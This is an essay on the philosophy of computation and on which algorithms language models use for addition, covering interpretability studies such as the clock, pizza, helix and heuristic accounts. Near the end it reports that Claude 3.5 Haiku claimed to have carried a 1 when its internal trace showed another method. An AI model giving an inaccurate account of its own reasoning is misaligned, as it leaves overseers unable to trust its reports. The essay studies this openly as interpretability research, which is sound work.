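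*Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* (Maley, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "function". One is a causal role, such as a pigment's role in making some irises green, which serves no purpose. The other is a purpose, as when the heart beats to pump blood. The mechanistic account requires functions of the second kind. The parts of a chip have them because engineers designed every adder and register to do something, but nobody designed the parts of a trained network.

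### Whether training gives a network's parts functions

On one influential theory, hearts have the function of pumping because pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is why there are hearts today. Training resembles this process in some ways. In its simplest form, it repeatedly changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss, which is large when the network gave the actual next token a low probability, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose, and η is a small step size. A weight therefore has its present value partly because of how earlier values affected the network's predictions. This suggests an argument:

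1. A part has the function of doing whatever explains why it is there, or why it is the way it is.
2. The parts of a trained network are the way they are because they improved its predictions.
3. One group of weights improved predictions by working out when to carry.
4. So that group has the function of working out when to carry.

One objection is that natural selection needs a population whose members reproduce, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. Defenders can answer that learning in animals doesn't need a population either. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued in 1988 that learning can give an internal state the function of indicating something, because rewards lead the animal's brain to use that state to control behaviour.

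The third premise is harder to defend. A group of weights might owe its values to some other task, or to the random numbers that training started with. When researchers suppress part of a finished network and the network then gets sums wrong, they learn what the part does now. They would also have to examine earlier stages of training to learn why it is there. Developers sometimes save copies of the network from those stages, as they did for the Pythia models, which lets researchers check.

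It is also unclear whether the function would be to add. Initial training rewards a network for predicting text, and if a document contains the error "36+59=94", the rule above makes 94 more likely. On this view, the weights' function is to predict what people write after a sum. The case for addition is stronger when developers train the model further by rewarding correct answers. The developers' intentions might also give the chatbot as a whole the function of answering correctly. But they had no intentions about a carried 1, so their intentions don't give the internal steps a function.

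### When a model adds wrongly

Suppose a computer's task is to compute a function f, but on input i it produces something other than f(i). The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, on a causal account, the computer has simply computed another function, g. On the mechanistic account, it has miscomputed, because computing f is its function and it failed to do so.

A language model that answers 94 when the correct answer is 95 may have several functions, and it can fail at one while succeeding at another. Unless there was a hardware fault, the chips did what the weights required, so they did not miscompute. The network may have done well as a predictor of text, for instance if the prompt was a page of a pupil's homework on which most of the sums were wrong. It failed as an assistant that people built to answer questions. Even then, the network may have given 95 a probability of 0.9 and the software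 happened to pick 94, in which case the forward pass may have contained no error.

In 1950 Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as those caused by an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion, which can arise only when the machine's output has a meaning. By that standard, most wrong sums from language models are errors of conclusion.

The idea of miscomputation is most useful for the steps inside a model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, one pathway estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. If such a model answered 85 instead of 95, a researcher might find that the second pathway had worked and the first had produced an estimate ten too low. Saying that the first pathway miscomputed locates the fault. The whole network still computed some function, since any finished run fits some function, but that description gives no reason to repair one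 pathway rather than the other.

Some wrong answers may be neither correct computations nor miscomputations. If the training text contained hardly any sums of eight-digit numbers, adding such numbers can't explain why any part of the network is the way it is. A model that gets these sums wrong is therefore not failing at a function that training gave it, although it may still fall short of what its developers wanted.

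### Whether medium flexibility includes too much or too little

Maley argues that medium independence, an older name for medium flexibility, cannot distinguish computing systems from others. Maley's example is an ordinary lawn sprinkler. Its input is water at a certain pressure, its internal state is the position of the nozzle, and its output is water at a certain pressure and speed. Piccinini counts any map from inputs and internal states to outputs as a rule, so a rule connects the three.

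Maley points out that a physical mechanism can't respond to an abstract "high", only to something like 4.5 to 5.5 volts, so the rules have to concern physical quantities. Roughly, if a rule about volts can be medium-independent, it is hard to see why a rule about water pressure can't, and then far too many things would count as computing. If we insist on rules that mention no particular quantity, we need a further mapping from "high" to volts. Engineers provide that mapping for calculators, but nobody provides one for neurons, so neurons would count as computing only if we had assumed from the start that they do.

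One could reply that the sprinkler's function is to water a lawn, which requires water, but one could equally say that a neuron's function is to release particular chemicals onto particular cells. Describing the neuron's function as transmitting a signal, whatever carries it, assumes much of what the account should establish. Shagrir accepts that computing requires medium independence and agrees with Piccinini that it requires something more, but doubts that this is a function with a purpose.

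Language models meet the condition easily. Operators run the same weights on chips from different makers and get the same text, apart from the effects of rounding, and users don't care which chips produced it. But the condition doesn't help determine which algorithm a model uses, because adding with a stored table of sums and adding by carrying digits are equally independent of the material that implements them.

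### No computation without representation

Shagrir proposes that the missing element is meaning. This tradition's slogan, "no computation without representation", comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In Shagrir's version, a computing system implements some formal structure, some of its physical quantities represent things, and its input-output function mirrors a relation among those things. A calculator, for example, turns voltage patterns that represent 36 and 59 into a pattern that represents their sum.

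The mathematical theory of computation doesn't mention representation, which critics of semantic theories take as a sign that computing doesn't need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that painting a picture also involves representations. A semantic theory therefore has to specify which ways of handling them count as computing, and it may need a non-semantic definition of computing to do that.

Shagrir's main argument starts from a device that implements two automata at once. Suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can be low (under 2.5 volts), medium (2.5 to 5 volts) or high (over 5 volts). Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and every other pair gives a medium output.

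| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column describes an AND gate and the fourth describes an OR gate. Exchanging the names of high and low voltage also turns AND into OR, but here the two descriptions group the voltages differently. Both groupings fit everything the gate does or would do with other inputs.

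Suppose one copy of the gate is in a bank vault, where a high voltage means someone has turned a key, and another is in a burglar alarm, where anything above 2.5 volts means a sensor has detected movement. We would say the first computes AND and the second computes OR, although they are physically identical. Their internal structure can't explain the difference, since each gate has both structures. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines which computation a gate performs.

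One could answer that the gate computes only the three-level function in the first two columns. The robust mapping account supports this, because more can be inferred about the inputs from a low output than from an AND gate's 0. But real transistors have many more than three distinguishable levels, so applied strictly, this answer would imply that engineers are wrong about what their chips compute.

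Another objection, which Shagrir's book calls "externalism without content", is that a gate's surroundings can determine which function it computes without any appeal to meaning. If the vault's bolt has a motor that turns only above 5 volts, the gate works as an AND gate there whether or not its voltages represent keys. This objection applies well to neural networks, because later layers can do what the motor does. A neuron that computes ReLU(v − 5), where v plays the role of the voltage, outputs 0 unless v is above 5, so it treats low and medium values alike. If other neurons have a threshold of 2.5, the network may be using both gates at once. Those who think computation requires meaning can still reply that only a reader comes after the final output, and that the numeral "95" is the right answer only because of what it means.

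Semantic theorists also disagree about which meanings matter. Externalists think that a state's content depends partly on its surroundings. If people on a distant planet wrote the same texts as we do but used "water" to refer to a different liquid, a network trained there could have exactly the same weights as one trained here. On the externalist view, it would still perform a different computation. Frances Egan thinks the relevant contents are mathematical, such as numbers and functions, and these are the same for physical duplicates. Researchers who study only a network's weights and activations would also need to know where its training text came from if externalists are right, but not if Egan is.

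### When an activation represents something

Machine-learning researchers call almost any activation a representation, so the semantic account is uninformative about networks without a stricter test. In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for representation in language models. An activation pattern must carry information about a property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

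Probes provide evidence about the first condition, and interventions provide evidence about the second. A model can meet one condition without meeting the other. For example, OLMo-2-1B seemed to meet only the first condition for its beliefs about a source.

The third condition is needed because a pattern that means whatever sets it off can never be wrong. Suppose a feature that usually responds to sums with a carry also responds to 31+52, which has none. The feature might mean "there is a carry" and be wrong here, or it might mean "there is a carry, or the sum is 31+52" and be right. To count the response as a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the simpler meaning. Many philosophers look for that reason in the feature's function, or what it is supposed to indicate, so whether training gives features functions also matters to the semantic account.

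*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state R of a system to represent a feature z, without claiming that all are necessary. The conditions are that R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly with respect to z, and R plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets, which a person exploits by navigating with it but not by mopping up milk with it. Robust behaviour isn't upset by small changes in circumstances, but it doesn't have to be successful. Yetman thinks that someone who reliably gets lost because they always hold the map upside down still has a map.

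Yetman uses these conditions to argue against the view that language models only memorise text and look up likely continuations. Yetman argues that this view fails in some important cases, leaving representation as the only viable explanation. Critics can question whether these are the only two explanations available. The conditions also don't separate them perfectly. In a network with a complete table of two-digit sums, each entry would carry information about a sum and help cause a reliable answer. The table would fail on longer numbers, but the addition method taught in school can also break down if the numbers are long enough, so how robust the behaviour has to be is a matter of degree.

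Even if a model represents something, it may represent only text, and Yetman takes no position on this. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers models whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. The best-known argument that such models can't represent the world comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns the patterns in two people's messages so well that it can take the place of one of them. It can reply sensibly about coconuts, though it has never encountered one.

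One reply is that a representation can depend on shared structure instead of direct contact with what it represents, as a map does. Researchers have found that some language models' activations for colour words are similar or different in somewhat the same way as the colours themselves. In other models, a linear probe could place events in time and landmarks in space. But structural matches are easy to find, and Iwan Williams warns that a match alone shows nothing about representation. Some matches may be coincidences. Others may exist only because the model tracks patterns in how people write about colours, and those patterns resemble the similarities and differences among the colours.

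Iwan Williams argues that a match gives a state its meaning only if the system exploits the match and this explains the system's success at some task. In a rat's hippocampus, for example, cells respond to particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. Some models of route planning explain how the rat could use this pattern to find a short way to its goal. A model trained on text faces a difficulty because its tasks also seem to concern only text. Williams thinks such models might overcome this difficulty, and regards it as an open empirical question whether they represent the world.

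The challenge is less serious for addition. Nobody has seen or touched the number 95, so the model is no worse off than people are in that respect. If people can represent numbers by following the relations between them, there is good reason to think that a network that uses the same relations to produce its answers represents numbers too. The challenge is also less serious for models that receive images or control equipment, since they have contact with more than text.

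### Relabelling the lights

Searle raises a different objection, that physical states are symbols only for an observer. Adam Shai's post *Pondering computation in the real world* illustrates this with a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. Two toggles set the inputs, one light shows the ones digit of the sum, and another shows the twos digit. If someone swaps the labels on the lights, the result for 0+1 becomes 2 and the result for 1+1 becomes 1. The circuit no longer computes addition, although nothing in it has changed. Shai suggests that the computation may depend on an observer as well as on the physics.

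Relabelling doesn't change which toggles switch which lights on and off, or how much information the lights carry about the toggles. That amount is 1.5 bits if all four settings of the toggles are equally likely. One reader replied to the post that the circuit looks like a computer because of the relation between its inputs and outputs, whatever function we say it computes.

Language models have labels too. The network outputs a list of scores, and a table in the software determines which score belongs to which token. If someone shuffled this table, the model might answer "36+59=" with "giraffe", although every activation would be the same. Anyone who worked out the shuffle could recover the answers with one fixed list of replacements. Unlike the mapping that made a rock play chess, this list would do none of the computation, so the network must be doing the addition.

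Shai's suggestion is partly right. Whether the circuit adds numbers, and doesn't just light up in a pattern, depends on what people take the lights to mean. People settled what numerals mean long before anyone built a language model, and a researcher who studies the model's sums isn't free to change those meanings.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, takes the dependence on observers much further. Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wants to show that no program could make a computer conscious, and argues for this from a claim about computation in general:

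1. A physical system implements a computation only if some mapping assigns its physical states to abstract states.
2. Abstract states are concepts, and concepts exist only in beings that have experiences.
3. Physics provides stable states, but never a finite set of symbols.
4. So nothing computes unless an experiencing being, a "mapmaker", has assigned symbols to its states.

The third premise rests on a distinction between discretisation and alphabetisation. Discretisation happens without anyone's help, as when a transistor settles near 5 volts. Alphabetisation means treating a whole range of voltages as one symbol, such as 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation. Lerchner infers that the mapmaker's rules, rather than the physics, determine the computation.

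Lerchner's main illustration is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One key for reading the voltages makes the series a melody, another makes it the same melody backwards, and a third makes it a stream of share prices. Nothing in the voltages favours one key over the others. Lerchner uses this to argue against Piccinini, who holds that a mechanism's own organisation determines which states count as its digits. Lerchner means the argument to cover neural networks too. Chips store their seemingly continuous vectors as floating-point numbers, each a symbol from a finite set that engineers chose. Lerchner thinks an analogue chip would face the same problem, because calling one of its states a "hidden state" already treats it as a symbol.

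The second premise is the weakest. People need concepts to understand what a carry is, but it doesn't follow that someone must have those concepts for a step in a process to depend on whether two digits add up to ten or more. Similarly, people need the concept of an ellipse to describe planets' orbits as ellipses, but planets moved in ellipses before anyone had that concept.

One objection to the third premise is that a circuit's gates already group voltages by responding to all the voltages in a group in the same way. Engineers choose to call one of these groups "1", but once they have built a gate, its response determines which voltages belong to that group.

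Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, develop this reply by separating three kinds of choice. The first is how to label a system's states, as in the melody example. The second is where the system ends, which variables to describe and which interventions to consider. The third, which comes after those, is how finely to group the states. Labels can't be wrong about a system, because every set of labels leads to the same predictions about interventions, but a choice of variables or grouping may predict effects that the interventions don't produce. Ma and Kanai conclude that Lerchner's argument succeeds for labels but doesn't extend to the other choices. They also raise Chalmers's objection to Putnam's proof, since the melody is only a single run.

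In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) side with Lerchner. They object that mechanistic accounts still rely on choices about a system's states and boundaries that the physical facts don't settle. Ma and Kanai concede part of this, since they offer no rule by which a system determines its own boundary. But a choice can determine which question we ask without determining the answer. For example, a researcher who chooses to look for a carry in a network's tenth layer may not find one.

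Shagrir's gate is a harder case for them, because both groupings of its voltages predict every intervention correctly. Ma and Kanai suggest that a measure such as effective information could choose between groupings. For a gate, this is the amount of information the output carries about the inputs when we set the inputs to each combination equally often. It is about 0.81 bits for both the AND and OR descriptions and 0.99 for the three-level description. The measure therefore ranks the three-level description highest and can't distinguish between AND and OR. To say that the gate in the vault computes AND, we have to refer to something outside the gate.

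### Who encodes and decodes

The computer scientists and physicists Clare Horsman, Susan Stepney and colleagues published a framework in 2014 in which computing requires a user, though the user doesn't have to be conscious. They describe computing as a kind of scientific experiment run in reverse. A physicist testing a theory calculates what should happen, runs the experiment and compares the outcome with the prediction. Someone using a computer already trusts the theory of how the hardware behaves, and runs the hardware to get the result of the calculation. To add 01 and 10, the user encodes the numbers as voltages, lets the hardware run and decodes the final voltages as 11.

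Horsman and colleagues hold that a physical system computes only if there is a well-tested theory of the device, a way of encoding inputs and decoding outputs, and at least one physical operation that turns inputs into outputs. The decoded result must also match the abstract calculation closely enough for the purpose. Without encoding and decoding, they argue, the system is just changing state, so their account does not imply that everything computes.

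Something must do the encoding and decoding, and Horsman and colleagues call it the computational entity. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020), a later paper in the same framework, describes this entity as the owner of the computation. They insist that its presence is an objective matter. An onlooker can find out whether a student is using a calculator. If a cat walked across a keyboard and happened to type a program for solving an equation, the idea that the cat was solving it would be a poor hypothesis. An AI program could also be the entity if it used a calculator to find answers that it hadn't worked out itself.

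The framework has the odd consequence that if nobody decodes a machine's final state, the machine did not compute, even though it went through the same changes as it would have if someone had. Horsman and colleagues compare this to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which in their view communicated nothing during the centuries when nobody could read them. Many people would say instead that the hieroglyphs still had a meaning during that time, and that the machine computed an answer even though nobody read it.

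A chatbot conversation fits the framework well at the input and the output. The user's words become token numbers and then voltages, and the final voltages become words the user reads. Engineers also have a well-tested theory of the chips. But the user knows nothing about any carried 1 inside the model, so it is less clear who encodes and decodes it.

The designers of an ordinary program can say what every intermediate state stands for, because they develop the program in stages. Horsman and colleagues describe how designers refine decimal addition into binary addition and then into machine instructions, checking at each stage that the new version does the same as the one before. Training produces a network without such stages, so nobody decides how the network should encode a carry.

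If the model's internal states had to be decoded by a researcher with a probe, the model would have begun to carry digits only when somebody ran the probe, even though it was giving the same answers for the same physical reasons the day before. Researchers who look for an algorithm in a model believe they are discovering something that was already there.

Perhaps earlier layers encode the carry and later layers decode it. Horsman and colleagues allow circuits and photodetectors to encode and decode, and *When does a control system compute?* (2026) applies the same framework to control systems, whose physical parts do the encoding themselves. But one part of almost any system responds to another, so if responding to a state is enough to decode it, the requirement no longer distinguishes computers from rocks.

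Horsman and colleagues' remarks about human computers suggest a better answer. Before electronic machines, organisations employed rooms full of people who each did a small part of a long calculation. A clerk could pass a carried 1 to the next desk without knowing what the calculation was for. In their framework, these clerks were parts of the computer, and the computational entity was whoever set the problem and read the result. Like the clerks, a network's layers are parts of the computer, and the user is the computational entity.

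On this reading, one user is enough for the whole run, including its intermediate states. But the person who set the problem would get the same answer whether the clerks carried digits or looked up sums in a printed table, and so might not know which they did. To find out, someone would have to go into the room and see what happened when a clerk passed on a different number.

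## Same answers by different steps: which algorithm a language model runs

A clerk who adds by carrying digits and a clerk who looks up sums in a printed table compute the same function, because a function only pairs each input with an output. An algorithm also specifies intermediate results and how they depend on one another, so a system runs the algorithm only if it produces those results and uses them as specified. In the school method for 36+59, for example, adding 6 and 9 produces a carried 1, which is added to 3 and 5 to give the 9 in 95.

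How much detail belongs to an algorithm is partly a choice. In column addition, writing the carried 1 above the column instead of below it wouldn't count as a different method. It is harder to decide whether adding the tens first and correcting them afterwards would. Anyone who claims that two systems run the same algorithm therefore has to specify how closely their steps must agree.

### A long chain of steps in a few layers

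Many algorithms keep a state and update it whenever an input arrives. A finite automaton does this by a fixed rule,

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

where σ_t is the input at step t and q_t is the state after it. The parity automaton, for instance, records whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. Each 1 flips its state and each 0 leaves the state alone. Given 100 inputs, it takes 100 steps, one after another.

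A transformer usually has far fewer layers than its text has tokens, so it can't devote a layer to each step. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that it often doesn't need to. One layer is enough to compute parity. An attention head averages the inputs so far by weighting all the tokens equally. Multiplying that average by the position gives the number of 1s, and the feed-forward part determines whether that number is odd.

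| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the automaton's sequence of states. But the network doesn't compute any entry from the one before it, and it can compute all six at once.

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the number of inputs. A network that memorised every possible sequence would qualify, but for 100 binary inputs it would need about 10³⁰ entries. They therefore focus on shortcuts that need far less width.

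"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The shortcut treats each input as an operation on states and combines neighbouring operations. For example, if 1 flips between two states and 0 leaves the state unchanged, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 become flip, stay, flip, flip, stay, flip, stay, stay. Combining these in pairs gives flip, stay, flip, stay, then flip, flip, and finally stay. This takes three rounds instead of eight steps, and 100 inputs would take seven rounds.

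A transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate many automata on inputs of any length. The proof uses a theorem published by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes in 1965 to break these automata down into counters and resettable memory cells. One exception is the automaton that tracks the order of five objects as they are shuffled. If the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as complexity theorists generally believe, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate this automaton on sequences of every length.

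Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-style networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs produced a network that got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences, although training was unstable. They don't claim that the networks learned the constructions in the proofs, but some attention heads spread their attention evenly over the earlier tokens, as counting requires.

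The networks' mistakes also suggest that they counted. In the parity task, half the training inputs were 1s, and fewer than one in 10,000 such sequences contains more than 70 of them. When the researchers changed the proportion of 1s, the networks' accuracy fell and was lowest for counts that had been rare in training, while a recurrent network remained perfectly accurate. The parity automaton doesn't have this weakness because it never keeps a count.

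### Whether the shortcut implements the automaton

Under the simple mapping account, which algorithm a network runs depends on how the software schedules the work. The natural mapping pairs the network's result at position t with the state q_t. If the network processes the whole sequence at once, the results all appear together instead of one after another, so this mapping fails. If the inputs arrive one by one, the same network produces the results in the right order and the mapping succeeds. It seems wrong for scheduling to determine the network's algorithm when the weights are the same in both cases.

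The causal account gives a more stable answer. If a researcher flips the parity at position 3, every later state of the automaton flips too, but nothing later changes in the one-layer network, because attention reads the original inputs and not the earlier parities. So the network implements "count the 1s, then check whether the count is odd" rather than the automaton, at least if we exclude contrived alignment maps.

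A network that combines operations in pairs has a third causal structure. Overwriting the combined effect of the first four inputs would change the final state but not the state at position 2. The automaton, the counter and the pairwise method always produce the same outputs, but interventions can distinguish all three.

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, uses the result about shortcuts to argue for a general view of language models. In a GPT-style model, each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, so what the network computes for the first few words doesn't depend on the words that follow. Klein points out that the same is true of the function f_A, which maps a string of inputs to the sequence of states that an automaton A would go through. Klein proposes that a language model computes f_A for some automaton A that could have produced the training text. The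 model may do so by shortcuts, without being organised like A or like a human speaker.

Klein contrasts this with the branching structures that people seem to use for grammar. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant" it is a noun. The model's vectors at "fish" are the same in both sentences, because the words that show which meaning is intended come later. Klein concedes that a later position could hold a corrected analysis of the whole sentence, but sees no obvious mechanism for this. That is probably too pessimistic, since the vector at "giant" can draw on the one at "fish" through attention, and human listeners also have to reinterpret earlier words. Klein archived the paper as a draft in August 2025, standing by the general argument but not entirely happy with this version.

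The proposal about automata also needs a limit on size. For texts up to a given length, there is always an automaton whose state is the whole text so far, and any network that reads from left to right computes some relabelling of its states. So the proposal is informative only if a much smaller automaton would work. Klein suggests that the success of transformers may show that one would, but experiments are needed to identify it.

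### Adding on a clock face

Small networks that learn to add can also reach the same answers in different ways. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, where 10+3 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add on a clock with 59 hours. The networks learned to place the numbers on circles, so that each number *a* had an angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/59.

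Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described one method for such networks, now known as the clock. It adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.

Zhong and colleagues found a second method, which they named the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre that corresponds to half of a+b, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The network doubles the angle using absolute values, which its neurons can compute more easily than products. The score for c is

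|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

On an ordinary clock face, the extra factor is 0.87 for 3 and 5, 0.26 for 1 and 6, and 0 for 1 and 7, which are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the pizza algorithm gives the same result for both pairs even though their sums are 8 and 10. A clock with 59 hours has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. Networks overcome this by using several circles with different values of w.

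One of the two main networks had ordinary attention, and the other gave every token a constant share. The pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' vectors, so a small change to either vector should affect the scores in the same way. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the constant-attention network reached 99.4% and the ordinary one 33.4%. When the researchers kept only one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

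These two networks can give the same answer with different scores. If the whole list of scores counts as the output, they compute different functions, and someone could tell them apart without looking inside. Whether two networks compute the same function in different ways therefore depends on what counts as the output.

Changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other. Networks often ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. Zhong and colleagues also found more complicated solutions that didn't use circles.

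Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clocks and pizzas share one algorithm at a coarser level, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem implies, for example, that 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons gives higher scores to answers at regular intervals, such as every 3.93 numbers round the circle of 59. Each group leaves many candidates, and combining a few groups narrows them to one.

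The two findings are compatible, because causal abstraction allows one simple model to abstract two different detailed ones. But if we drop every intermediate variable, all that remains is "adds correctly", which is equally true of the clock, the pizza and a stored table. A shared description is useful to the extent that it still rules out some algorithms, as this one does by specifying how the groups narrow down the answer.

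### Angles in a language model

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for a similar method in three language models. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that much of a model's vector for a number a fits a pattern of nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this pattern a helix because it combines a line with circles. The circle with T = 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so it encodes the last digit.

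Adding angles on these circles would give the right sum. On the circle with T = 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same direction as 180° and stands for a last digit of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their total of 342° stands for 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with a different first number and replaced the vector at that number with either the real vector for a or an approximation of it. They then measured how much the score for the original answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 8.34 with the real vector, 7.21 with the nine-quantity helix, 6.13 with a standard statistical summary and 3.09 with a polynomial in a. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, which suggests that the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit anything. The helix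 did worse than the statistical summary for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the model probably represents more about numbers than the helix captures.

They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a+b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When they set all but about 1% of the neurons to their average values, the model still solved 80% of the problems.

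Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they say they don't know the mechanism. The clock and the pizza differ in this step, while both begin with numbers on circles and end with scores that point to the sum. The experiments are therefore good evidence that GPT-J represents numbers as angles and forms a representation of their sum, but much weaker evidence that it uses the clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock might be one of several methods working together.

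### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in two Llama 3 models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They identified the most important components by replacing one component's activity at a time with its activity on another problem. The circuit they found in Llama3-8B preserved 96% of the model's performance, by a measure based on the score for the right answer.

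They then examined single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high performance on a given operation. Many responded to a simple pattern in the problem, such as an even first number or a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers that fitted. For 226−68, several such neurons each raise the score for 158 a little, and together they make it the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a bag of heuristics. An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic.

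Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the type, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong involved more heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, so a lack of relevant heuristics did not explain its errors. However, the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer on the problems it got wrong. Saved copies of Pythia-6.9B showed that the heuristics built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

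Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types themselves. They assign a neuron to a type if its activity overlaps enough with the expected pattern. The 91% success rate therefore shows that their categories cover the neurons well, but other categories might cover them too.

### A rough sum and an exact digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two pathways to add 36 and 59. In the trace by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), one pathway uses features for "about 36" and "about 60" to produce a rough sum near 92. The other uses a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 to produce the final 5. This feature works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

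The two pathways can produce 95 without a carried 1, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The size of the rough estimate already reflects whether there is a carry. An interchange intervention that tests for the carry as a separate variable might well fail on a model like this, even though the model adds correctly.

The same table-like feature, for "6 and 9", also helps in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It responded in a column of astronomical measurements, where one interval began at minute 6 and intervals lasted about 39 minutes, so the next number was 45. It also responded in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year 1995. When Anthropic's researchers replaced it with a feature for "9 and 9", the predicted year became 1998. So the model reuses this step in different contexts and does not simply store whole answers.

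Claude said afterwards that it had carried the 1, but the trace for its one-word answer in that conversation contained the same rough and exact features as before. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to describe addition from people's descriptions and learning to do it through a separate process. People can also be wrong about their own methods, but the mismatch here is easy to explain because nothing in training on text rewards a model for making its descriptions match its activations.

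### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the level of description. The trigonometric study examines what a whole vector encodes, and the heuristics study examines when a single neuron responds. A neuron that reads the circle with T = 2 responds to even or odd numbers, one that reads the circle with T = 10 responds to particular last digits, and one that reads the line or the circle with T = 100 can respond to numbers in a particular range. Nikankin and colleagues class these kinds of patterns as heuristics. The choice of models can't be the only cause of the disagreement, because both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

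The Claude trace fits this picture. Its exact pathway serves the same function as the circle with T = 10, and its rough pathway serves the same function as the line or the large circle. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model, and nobody has shown that its features form a helix.

Researchers still disagree about whether the pieces belong to one algorithm. On the trigonometric account, the model builds a single representation of the sum, which later layers read, while on the heuristic account, many independent rules each make certain answers more likely. Switching off neurons doesn't settle this, because a neuron that helps to add angles may be active on only part of a circle. Removing it would then mostly damage the sums that fall there, just as removing a heuristic would mostly damage the sums it applies to.

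A better experiment would replace only the circle with T = 10 in the first number's vector, for many pairs of numbers. If the model adds angles, the last digit of the answer should change correctly whatever the second number is, even for pairs whose sums the model rarely saw in training. If it uses separate rules, the change should work for some pairs and fail for others in no simple pattern. The replacement in the citation, which turned 1995 into 1998, is a single test of this sort.

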